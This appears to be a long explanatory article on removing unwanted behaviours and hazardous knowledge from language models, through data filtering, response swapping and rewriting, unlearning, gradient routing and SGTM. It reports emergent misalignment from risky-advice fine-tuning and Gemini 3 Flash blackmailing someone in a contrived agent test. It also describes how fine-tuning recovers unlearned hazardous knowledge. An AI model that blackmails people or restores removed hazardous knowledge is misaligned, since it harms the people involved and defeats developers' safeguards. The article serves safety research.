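In the simplest method, a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated every example from −5 to 5 on how much it might reinforce the habit, even indirectly.

For each habit and method, Rosser and Lee removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples, repeated the SFT and tested the new model. They compared it with a model trained without a random 10%, and later did the same with 25%.

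### What filtering left in place

Refusal was the only habit that filtering clearly reduced. For the other six, removing the examples that the methods picked out generally reduced the habit no more than removing the same number at random. The one apparent exception was filtering with a probe to reduce references to ethical frameworks. But the retrained model behaved like the midtrained one on every other habit too, so this training run had probably failed to produce an assistant.

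The result for validating feelings is especially surprising. Only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". The filters removed about 2,500 documents, but the model still told users their feelings were valid as often as before. Rosser and Lee don't report how many of the 50 each method caught, or the effect of removing only those 50.

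To reduce the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers removed more and more examples chosen by the language-model judge. The habit weakened, but random removal worked at least as well at every stage. They also tried stripping out the markers that produce bold text instead of deleting examples, but the share of answers with bold text didn't fall.

A different experiment suggests why. Rosser and Lee trained one copy of the midtrained model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. Both models leaned liberal and presented both sides, even though programming exercises have no obvious connection with either habit. They also used bold text and validated feelings, but these tendencies were weaker. Refusal didn't increase.

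Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular examples. To test this, Rosser and Lee took the 25% of examples that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal and added them to the coding data. The model trained on this mixture refused more than the one trained on data with the top 10% filtered out.

### A control in which filtering worked

These failures would mean little if the attribution methods didn't work, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a case of emergent misalignment. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, as in the original insecure-code experiment by Betley and colleagues. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect didn't arise when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar effects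 from bad advice in eight other areas, from health to car maintenance.

Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They then used each method to select 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove. After retraining, they asked the model eight questions 100 times each and had GPT-4o judge whether the answers were misaligned.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers |
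|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Shift in internal activity | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| Known source of each example | 6,000 | 0% |

The judge caught 97.3% of the risky examples, and the 163 it missed weren't enough to cause any measurable misalignment. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activity-shift method did but left twice as much misalignment, so some examples probably contribute more to misalignment than others.

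Other researchers have found the same. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) used an attribution method to rank the examples in a bad-advice dataset, then trained models on different tenths of it. How misaligned each model became depended on how highly its examples were ranked. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that training on only the highest-ranked 10–20% of examples can make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture.

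So the methods can find harmful examples, and removing them can work. But the control was much easier than the main experiment, because half of the data was bad, all the bad examples were on one subject, and Rosser and Lee removed exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. Nobody knows how many examples contribute to a habit like presenting both sides, or what those examples look like.

Another counterexample comes from training data that nobody had deliberately corrupted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model. During DPO, its training on pairs of responses, the model became more willing to help with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a request for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words.

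Xiao and Aranguri used a probe to rank all 378,000 pairs. Many of the top-ranked pairs had a harmful answer labelled as better than a refusal. Removing the top 30,000, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63% and did not worsen results on tests of maths, instruction following or unnecessary refusals. This fits Rosser and Lee's finding that refusal was the one habit they could filter, because the harmful behaviour is essentially a failure to refuse.

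### Objections to the OLMo experiment

The reduced training run produced a rather poor assistant. By Rosser and Lee's measure, the midtrained model gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 14.5% of the time, their own model 49%, and the published OLMo model 98%. Some of the apparent increase in each habit may therefore have come from the model learning to act as a chatbot. Filtering can do little about a habit that the model already had but didn't show until it acted as one.

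Rosser and Lee checked for this by starting the midtrained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which helps it stay in the role. For some habits, it then matched the fine-tuned model. The two models still differed on bold text, refusal and validating feelings, the same three habits that were weaker after training on code alone.

In another test, they cut off the published model's responses just before a habit appeared and had the midtrained model continue them. The midtrained model usually showed the habit too, except when the habit was refusal or validating feelings. SFT itself seems to teach those two.

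A reader pointed out that much of OLMo's midtraining data resembles its SFT data, so the model had probably already trained on similar examples before the filtering began, which is a serious limitation. Rathi and Radford found that filtering medical text was far less effective when it started partway through training.

Rosser and Lee tried to address this by repeating some of the tests on a model without midtraining. They had to train it four times as long before it behaved like an assistant. Filtering worked somewhat better on this model, particularly for the habit of validating feelings, and training on code alone reproduced the habits less completely. They still considered the effect of filtering surprisingly small.

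Another reader disputed the result on bold text. In a quick replication with help from Claude, removing the bold markers reduced the habit when the edits covered the right documents, but not when they covered only the coding data. The reader believed that Rosser and Lee had edited only the coding data, although they wrote in their post that they removed the markers throughout the training data. In the replication, the midtrained model also already used bold text in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original. The reader warned that the replication might have errors too, so the result is best treated as unsettled.

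Another objection was that the post's title is too broad. A co-author agreed in the comments that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. The work therefore doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' success with weapons-related biology. Training on code can bring out a habit that a model has already picked up, but it can't supply missing facts about viruses.

### Swapping one teacher's answers for another's

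Developers often train a new model, called the student, on responses written by an existing model, called the teacher. Engels and Nanda replaced suspicious responses with a different teacher's responses to the same prompts, rather than only deleting them.

They studied three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after SFT:

- **Date confusion.** Asked to summarise documents dated 2026, the model doubts that it is really 2026.
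- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived test, the model acts as an agent, gets an opportunity to blackmail someone and takes it.
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong.

One experiment involved training the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash several times on the same 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's SFT data. One run used the original responses, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Other runs used new responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

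Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher, but not when the students were trained on OLMo's original responses. Students of the other two teachers also tended to resemble their teachers on these traits. These comparisons all used the same prompts, so the difference had to come from the responses. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's and hardly depended on the teacher.

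Engels and Nanda then tried to find out which responses mattered. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or OLMo's response mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 prompts where either response involved role-play. The table shows how treating these prompts differently from the rest affected the corresponding trait.

| Responses to the selected prompts | Responses to all other prompts | Result |
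|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | The trait appears |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | The trait disappears |
| None (prompts dropped) | Gemini's | The trait remains |
| None (prompts dropped) | OLMo's | The trait stays absent |

Swapping 5–7% of the responses was enough to remove either trait, while deleting those responses along with their prompts had almost no effect. A developer who had only tried deletion would have concluded that these examples didn't cause the traits.

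The result is more specific for date confusion than for blackmail. Engels and Nanda tried several other ways of selecting prompts. None affected date confusion more than a random selection of the same size would have, but nearly all affected blackmail. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts was enough to increase blackmail. These prompts were the most likely to include harmful requests, because one of the two models had refused them. Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, but examples without role-play can transmit the trait too.

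OLMo's own low blackmail score may be misleading, because the model almost never notices the opportunity for blackmail. This matters less for the swap itself, since Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity only slightly less often when trained on OLMo's responses, and was the least likely to go through with blackmail when it did notice.

Some of these traits may not be unique to Gemini, either. A reader commenting on the Google DeepMind post described a quick test in which two of Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

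### Mild examples and subliminal learning

Engels and Nanda list seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The most ordinary is that a filter removes obvious examples of a trait but misses mild ones. A filter for date confusion might remove every response denying that it is 2026 but keep many that only express suspicion about recent news. The student could then generalise from suspicion to denial.

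The swapping experiment doesn't rule this out, and Engels and Nanda say they can't yet distinguish it from less ordinary explanations. This explanation fits OLMo's habits less well, since a collection of coding problems is unlikely to contain many mildly liberal answers. Still, a judge may miss signals that a specialist would notice. A reader commenting on Rosser and Lee's post described earlier experiments in which a preference, such as one for Catholicism, passed to a student model even after researchers had removed every example that seemed to carry it. One of the post's authors suspected that an expert on Catholicism would have found a slight bias in every document.

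Subliminal learning is a stranger possibility, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
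2. They discard any output that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

A filter that looks for mentions of cats can't stop this, because the data contains none. If assistant habits spread in the same way, no judge could find the responsible examples by reading them.

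The effect is fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found that it first grows and then shrinks as the rank of the LoRA increases, and that it disappears when training adjusts all the weights. It also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one experiment, a model named wolves in 8.9% of its responses before it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves. After training with a rank-32 LoRA, this rose to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% without a system prompt.

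Subliminal learning is also unlikely to explain either study's results. Engels and Nanda describe it as a transfer between models that started from the same weights, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones. Rosser and Lee's student and its teachers also had different starting weights, because OLMo's SFT responses come from other model families. However, Rosser and Lee used LoRA at a rank where Nief and colleagues saw strong effects for some animals.

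### A bundled persona, or gaps filled from pretraining

Rosser and Lee favour an explanation based on personas. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. Because a character has many traits, examples that show some of them can bring out the others, much as a reader can tell from a few lines of dialogue what to expect from a familiar type of character.

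This would explain how coding problems made OLMo more liberal. If the midtrained model already associates a helpful, methodical assistant with liberal views and bold text, any training that selects this assistant will also bring out the views and the formatting. It would also explain why filtering failed, since nearly every SFT example shows the assistant at work. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Models fine-tuned on stories about human characters sometimes took on those characters' traits as assistants, although the stories weren't about the assistant.

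The tests without midtraining also fit this explanation. A model that has seen fewer assistant-like texts should have a less complete assistant persona and depend more on the SFT examples. Filtering did work better on the model without midtraining, and training it on coding problems reproduced fewer of the habits.

Validating feelings is harder to explain by persona. SFT seems to have taught this habit rather than just bringing it out, yet filtering the midtrained model's SFT data didn't remove it. Gemini's three traits also responded differently to the same changes in data, so they can't all depend on a single quality of "being Gemini". The persona explanation is flexible enough to fit many results after the fact, and one of its supporters in the discussion wondered how anyone could falsify it.

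The last explanation is that the SFT data leaves some behaviour unspecified, and the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining. For instance, deleting examples about dates leaves the model without guidance on how to respond to the year 2026. Most of its pretraining text comes from earlier years, so doubting the date would be a natural default.

But pretraining can't fully explain date confusion. Two runs started from the same pretrained model and dropped the same date prompts, yet date confusion remained when the other responses came from Gemini and stayed absent when they came from OLMo's data. The model's behavior without the dropped examples therefore depends on the rest of the SFT data, which suggests that mild examples or a persona formed during SFT contributes to date confusion.

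Pretraining is a more plausible source of negative emotion. After training on the same OLMo data, the Gemini model still expressed significantly more of it than OLMo did. Engels and Nanda think some frustrating exchanges in Gemini's own SFT data may also contribute to the trait, but didn't investigate further.

### Why redundancy defeats attribution

With both a persona and a mass of mild examples, many different parts of the dataset can produce the same behaviour. Suppose 20,000 of the 25,000 SFT examples each push the model slightly towards a certain habit, and any 2,000 of them are enough to establish it. Removing any one of them leaves 19,999, so the habit doesn't change. If we judge each example by the effect of removing it alone, we would conclude that none of them is responsible for the habit.

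Removing the 2,500 most influential examples wouldn't help either, because 17,500 influential examples would remain. Even with a perfect ranking, the developer would have to delete more than 18,000 examples, or 72% of the dataset, which would also remove much of what makes the model a useful assistant.

The ranking itself is also likely to be poor. Influence functions estimate the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight. Once a habit is fully established, such a change to any example makes almost no difference, so the scores may mostly reflect noise.

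In Rosser and Lee's experiment with narrow datasets, several habits appeared after training on coding problems alone and also after training on reasoning problems alone, so neither set was necessary. The redundancy was milder in the emergent-misalignment control, where deleting a random half of all the data, including half of the risky advice, lowered the rate of misaligned answers by only about a quarter.

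Redundancy doesn't prevent filtering when the examples that cause a behaviour are few and recognisable. Even if an attacker plants more copies of a backdoor than necessary, a defender who can identify them can delete them all without losing much other data. The judge did much the same with the risky financial advice. But the examples that cause general assistant habits may make up most of the dataset.

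Engels and Nanda similarly distinguish between behaviours that need a few particular examples, where attribution by removal works, and behaviours that any large enough subset can cause, where it fails. Swapping responses helps in the second case because it keeps the range of prompts the same however many responses change. It also gives the model examples of the opposite behaviour, whereas removal leaves the remaining examples to cause the original one. For date confusion, the student trained on hundreds of responses from teachers that didn't show Gemini's confusion about the date.

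### Rewriting examples instead of deleting them

Luo and colleagues found a similar difference without using a second teacher. They studied abstention, or declining to answer questions that have no reliable answer, in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the SFT examples, then deleted them, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses while keeping the instructions.

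Deleting the examples or giving them extra weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses as abstentions reliably made the models abstain more, and rewriting them as confident answers made the models abstain less. These effects were also larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples. So influence functions had found useful examples to change, even though deleting them achieved little.

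The researchers repeated the test with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table shows scores on HarmBench, where a higher score means safer behaviour. The unmodified model scored 0.841. The middle column is for the examples that influence functions ranked as most helpful for refusal.

| Change to the selected examples | Selected by influence | Selected at random |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 |
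| Rewritten to refuse | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Deleting the most helpful examples did slightly less damage than deleting random ones. Rosser and Lee succeeded in filtering refusal, which seems to conflict with this result, but they removed at least four times as large a share of the data and got their best results with probes and judges, not influence functions. The choice of which examples to rewrite also didn't always matter. On another safety test, rewriting random examples to comply (a score of 0.346) was almost as damaging as rewriting the selected ones (0.334).

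Rewriting examples can have larger side effects than deleting them. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the most helpful examples as refusals, the model's score on a test of unnecessary refusals fell from 0.516 to 0.252 because it turned down many more harmless requests. Goodfire's experiment swapped the labels on the highest-ranked pairs, so that the model learned to prefer the response it had previously learned to avoid. This cut harmful answers by 78%, compared with 63% for deletion, but slightly weakened the model's maths.

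Goodfire got an even larger reduction without judging individual examples. Twenty language models had written the responses in the DPO data, and leaving out the responses from the worst four models cut harmful answers by 84% with no loss in maths performance. This fits Engels and Nanda's finding that a student model's traits can depend on its teacher. It is also easier for developers to change which models' responses they include than to change thousands of separate examples.

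Rewriting also requires a clear idea of what the model should do instead. Luo and colleagues think their method works most naturally for behaviours with an obvious opposite, as complying is to refusing. A developer who wants to remove a political lean would have to decide what a neutral answer looks like and write it into examples that may not mention politics.

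## Separating knowledge inside the model so that it can be removed

Instead of deleting, swapping or rewriting training examples, a developer could train on everything, control which weights learn the unwanted part, and delete those weights afterwards. Ideally, the removal would last as well as filtering does, but the developer would not have to find every unwanted document. The idea became attractive because unlearning, which tries to separate knowledge that training has already mixed together, kept failing.

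### Scrambling a subject in a finished model

Rathi and Radford compared their medical filters with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). This method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), the paper that introduced the weapons-related questions. It needs a sample of forget text, a sample of retain text and a frozen copy of the original model. Training then adjusts a few layers to minimise

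loss = ‖*h*′(*x*<sub>f</sub>) − *c* · *u*‖² + *α* ‖*h*′(*x*<sub>r</sub>) − *h*(*x*<sub>r</sub>)‖²

where *h* is the original model's internal activity at a chosen layer, *h*′ is the activity after the change, *x*<sub>f</sub> is forget text and *x*<sub>r</sub> is retain text. The direction *u* is random but fixed, and *c* sets how far to push. The first term is small when every unwanted text produces the same meaningless activity. The second penalises changes on wanted text, and *α* sets the balance. (Circuit breaking, by contrast, has no such fixed destination.)

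An early version called CUT used a meaningful direction instead of a random one, found by subtracting the model's activity for "You are an expert at" a hazardous topic from its activity for "You are a novice at" the same topic. In a model with 7 billion weights, CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while the MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. But the model's knowledge of introductory virology also fell sharply.

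The removal looked thorough. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could barely recover the answers. In a larger model, an automated search for strings that extract an answer succeeded within 50 steps before unlearning but failed even with 2,500 steps after it, though this test used only two prompts. CUT doesn't stop anyone with the weights from teaching the model the material again, as the paper acknowledges.

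### Relearning some facts brings back others

If an unlearned model answers correctly after fine-tuning on the forgotten facts, the fine-tuning may have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They chose facts where knowing one doesn't help in guessing another, such as the years of major 20th-century events. They made a model unlearn all of them, fine-tuned it on four-fifths, and tested it on the rest. Any recovery on the last fifth must therefore come from knowledge still in the weights.

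Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

One study tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget text with normal training on the retain text. For knowledge from pretraining, fine-tuning on only 628 questions gave a recovery rate of at least 88% for every method, provided the unlearning had done little damage elsewhere. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's other abilities, most of its knowledge of the historical dates was still recoverable.

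The 88% figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because both accuracies include lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on four-way questions, a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. In that example, a recovery rate of 88% means that about 81% of the original model's advantage over guessing came back.

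The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger taught a model by fine-tuning and then tried to erase. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35%, though RMU again did badly. An unlearning test built on freshly taught facts may therefore make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining, but they tried only one such dataset.

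A low recovery rate wouldn't prove removal either, because a method could hide each fact separately, so that recovering some facts wouldn't expose the others. The test also doesn't suit a skill like programming, whose parts depend on one another.

Later work suggests that an attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts to recover them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that fine-tuning on harmless data that omits the forgotten content can restore it, and identifies syntax as a hidden cause. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) finds that, in networks that have learned logical clauses, fine-tuning on unrelated clauses can restore an erased one. The weights moved almost exactly opposite to the direction in which the erasure had pushed them. If language models behave the same way, unlearning leaves them close to their earlier state, and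 ordinary training can return them to it.

### Choosing which weights learn

Gradient routing separates knowledge during training instead. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the model predicts some text, and a backward pass, which computes how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. Training uses these values, called gradients, to update the weights. The method described in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies the signal that flows back through chosen parts of the network by a number that depends on the text. A value of 1 leaves training unchanged and 0 blocks the signal. A developer sets these numbers to control which parts of the model learn from which text.

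They used this for removal in three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add some extra neurons to the model.
2. **Route.** Train from scratch, and on unwanted text slow, stop or even reverse learning in the original neurons of the chosen layers, so that the new ones do most of the learning.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then briefly train on wanted text to repair the damage.

In a small test, researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of children's stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Filtering made this knowledge hardest to relearn when they labelled every such story, but gradient routing removed more of it when they labelled only some. Gradient routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew as they routed more text.

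Routing some of the forest stories also removes what the model learned from the rest, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Training on the labelled stories builds features for forests in the extra neurons. Those features also help predict the unlabelled forest stories, which reduces the remaining error, so the original neurons learn less about forests.

Results from another modular design support this explanation. Each story passed through only one module, either a forest module or a general module for everything else. The general module learned about forests from unlabelled forest stories, so deleting the forest module had no effect unless every forest story was labelled. Absorption seems to occur only if the reserved part of the model helps predict unlabelled text.

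Labels can also cover only a small part of the topic to be removed. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as " virus" and " vaccine", to a reserved region. Deleting that region at first raised the loss on ordinary web text even more than on virology papers. After a brief repair and some retraining on two virology documents, the loss on virology papers was still 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the measurement only lowered the virology increase to 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

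### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), by researchers working with Anthropic, introduces a version called Selective GradienT Masking (SGTM). It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the forget domain. The classifier labels only the text it can classify with high confidence, and training treats the three resulting groups differently.

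| Text | Forward pass | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | The whole model takes part | Only the reserved weights |
| Labelled as wanted | The reserved weights count as zero | Only the other weights |
| Unlabelled | The whole model takes part | All weights |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The rule for wanted text prepares the rest of the model for this by training it to predict without those weights. Unlabelled text follows the normal training procedure, so the method relies on absorption to direct any unwanted knowledge in that text into the reserved weights.

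SGTM also blocks updates differently from the original method. Cloud and colleagues blocked the signal as it passed back through the network, which also changed what earlier layers learned. SGTM lets the signal through and then discards the gradients for weights that shouldn't change. This does less harm to the model and keeps more of what it learns from the unwanted text out of the other weights.

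### Removing Spanish despite missed labels

Shilov and colleagues first trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. The largest model had 64 million weights, and they reserved one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 2,048 neurons in each layer for Spanish. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled. A filter would have kept this text in the corpus, and under SGTM the model trained on it as unlabelled text.

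With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, and clearly better than a filter that missed the same 1%. It was slightly worse at English, performing about as well as the filtered model had after 80% of training.

To find out how much Spanish had escaped into the other weights, the researchers compared SGTM with normal models trained on known amounts of Spanish. In one run, SGTM trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but ended up knowing only as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 965,000. They call the ratio leakage:

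leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

A filter's leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. In the 64-million-parameter model, SGTM's leakage stayed below 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled.

Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. This is encouraging, because larger models might otherwise learn more from the little data that a filter misses. But 64 million weights is tiny by current standards, so the trend needs testing on much larger models.

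The researchers also looked for absorption directly. They ran Spanish and English text through a trained model with no blocking and measured which weights the text would change. Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights and English mostly changed the others, so once the split exists, unlabelled text tends to reinforce it. However, they had trained this model with perfect labels, so the result shows that the split can maintain itself but not how it forms when labels are missing.

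This was an easy test because the missing labels were a random sample, as they were for Rathi and Radford's token filters. If a classifier missed a whole branch of a subject, the reserved weights might have fewer features that help to predict it. Cloud and colleagues' 20-token experiment suggests that absorption could still cover related text, but it doesn't show how far absorption would extend. The test was also easy because Spanish is much easier to separate from English than harmful biology is from harmless biology.

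### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The second experiment was closer to this problem. Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They added no artificial errors. Wikipedia's classifier gives each article a single topic, so an article about medicine or chemistry may contain a good deal of biology without being labelled as biology.

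They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives the "compute penalty", which, like Rathi and Radford's slowdown, expresses a result in terms of compute. A penalty of 95% means the model did only as well as a normal model trained with 5% of the compute.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
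|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5% |

SGTM removed the most biology, although the exact figure depends on extrapolating slightly below the smallest model the researchers trained. It also kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. The model apparently learned some medicine from the medical articles while the reserved weights absorbed much of the biology in them.

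SGTM still lost far more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than the weak filter did. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much of this knowledge a developer would give up to remove the last few per cent of biology. The better argument for SGTM is that, for any given loss on these subjects during training, it removed more biology than either filter.

Shilov and colleagues report that SGTM's loss of general knowledge, relative to a model trained without any filter, is equivalent to losing 5% of compute, or 6% elsewhere in the paper. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered model on general knowledge because the training time freed by the missing articles went to other subjects. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM's loss was equivalent to about 14% of compute (0.95 / 1.10 ≈ 0.86).

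A separate test with the Spanish stories covered the full range of classifier quality. SGTM's advantage over filtering was greatest when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. When the classifier found all of it, filtering removed the model's Spanish as well as SGTM did and generally preserved its English better. SGTM is most useful for subjects that are hard to classify, and a developer with an excellent classifier has little reason to use it.

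### How much retraining undoes it

Shilov and colleagues then tried to restore the models' knowledge of biology by fine-tuning them on an equal mixture of biology and other text. They measured how much biology text each model needed to predict biology text as well as the unfiltered model.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
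| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The Wikipedia corpus contained about 137 million tokens of biology. Undoing RMU therefore took about a tenth as much biology text as the original training, while undoing SGTM took about two-thirds, so the attacker had to teach the model much of the subject again.

SGTM might resist relearning partly because the model is weaker overall. To check, the researchers compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models were equally good at general knowledge. SGTM then took about as long to recover its biology knowledge as the weakly filtered model. The knowledge initially came back faster in SGTM, which suggests that deleting the reserved weights had hidden some of it without removing it.

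These results measure how well a model predicts text, and the models were too small for the WMDP questions to be useful. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM, like filtering, to be weak when a prompt supplies the missing information.

### One training run, several models

A developer could give vetted scientists the complete SGTM model, which still has its reserved weights, and release the version with those weights deleted to everyone else. With the settings from the main experiment, though, the complete model was poor at biology, with a compute penalty of 85%. Letting biology text update more of the model and reserving more neurons cut this penalty to 30%, but also made the removal less effective, lowering the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

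In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present GRAM, a method that puts sensitive knowledge into separate modules that a developer can switch on or off. One training run can therefore replace many runs with different filters. They found that filtering becomes more effective with scale, and that GRAM's effectiveness closely follows that of filtering. They also report that GRAM has an advantage over a fine-tuning-based alternative when labels are incomplete, but say this needs more study.

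All these methods have to be in place when pretraining starts. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, instead tried to move knowledge within finished models, using a design called mixture of experts. Such a model splits part of each layer into many small networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, works as follows:

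1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and add copies of them to each layer.
2. Weaken the originals, then continue training. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, and general text has to manage without them.
3. Remove the new experts and use a light dose of RMU on what remains.

For the final comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the models in the ordinary way on 250 million tokens that excluded life sciences. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores before and after this fine-tuning.

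| Model | Original | RMU alone, before / after | REX, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (35 billion weights) | 83.2% | 44.1% / 78.3% | 32.4% / 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 37.4% / 82.0% | 29.6% / 55.0% |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion weights) | 78.9% | 29.2% / 60.8% | 33.6% / 41.3% |

These models are much larger than SGTM's, and the difference between REX and RMU is striking. But the setup gave REX an advantage. Jin and colleagues reattached the new experts during fine-tuning and removed them again before testing, which also removed anything hazardous those experts had learned. The RMU models had no such removable part. This is a fair test of fine-tuning by a developer before release. Someone who downloads the public version would fine-tune it without those experts, so the table doesn't show how well REX withstands an attacker.

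REX also depends on RMU in at least one of the models. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, so much of the knowledge had stayed elsewhere in the model. The RMU step brought the score down to 29.6%. The new experts did hold some of the knowledge, since removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts had almost no effect.

In Qwen3.5, the whole procedure lowered the MMLU score by about 5 points, whereas RMU alone left it unchanged. As with filters, most of the decline was in subjects close to the removed knowledge. Biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline in the three models.

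### Measuring entanglement

To test whether entanglement inside the model really makes unlearning more damaging, researchers need a measure of how much the forget and retain domains overlap. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed an entanglement score:

*ES* = (*V*<sub>R</sub> + *V*<sub>F</sub>) / ½(‖*μ*<sub>R</sub> − *μ*‖² + ‖*μ*<sub>F</sub> − *μ*‖²)

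The model represents each example internally as a point in a high-dimensional space. The average points are *μ*<sub>R</sub> for the retain examples, *μ*<sub>F</sub> for the forget examples, and *μ* for both groups together. *V*<sub>R</sub> and *V*<sub>F</sub> are the average squared distances of the retain and forget examples from their own group's average. The score is high when the examples in each group are spread out and the two groups' averages are close together.

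Suppose the representations are points on a line, with retain examples at 1 and 3 and forget examples at 7 and 9. The group averages are 2 and 8, and the overall average is 5. Each group has a spread of 1, so the score is (1 + 1) / ½(9 + 9) ≈ 0.22. If the forget examples move to 3 and 5, the averages become 2, 4 and 3, and the score rises to (1 + 1) / ½(1 + 1) = 2. (This differs from Li and colleagues' measure in the 4chan experiment, which compares the directions of individual features.)

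Zhao and colleagues tested unlearning on image classifiers, using sets of 3,000 images to forget that had low, medium or high entanglement. Every unlearning method they tested did worse with high entanglement. But they varied entanglement by choosing different images, and the highly entangled ones may have been harder to forget for other reasons. For example, they also found that images a model has memorised more strongly are harder to unlearn.

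### Six models that differ in entanglement

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on Wikipedia. One used normal training throughout, and the other five used SGTM for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the steps. They used SGTM only to separate biology from the other subjects, so they didn't delete the reserved weights.

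The separation worked, according to the entanglement score and two other measures of distance between groups. Most of the change came between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models fell roughly into a more entangled set and a less entangled one.

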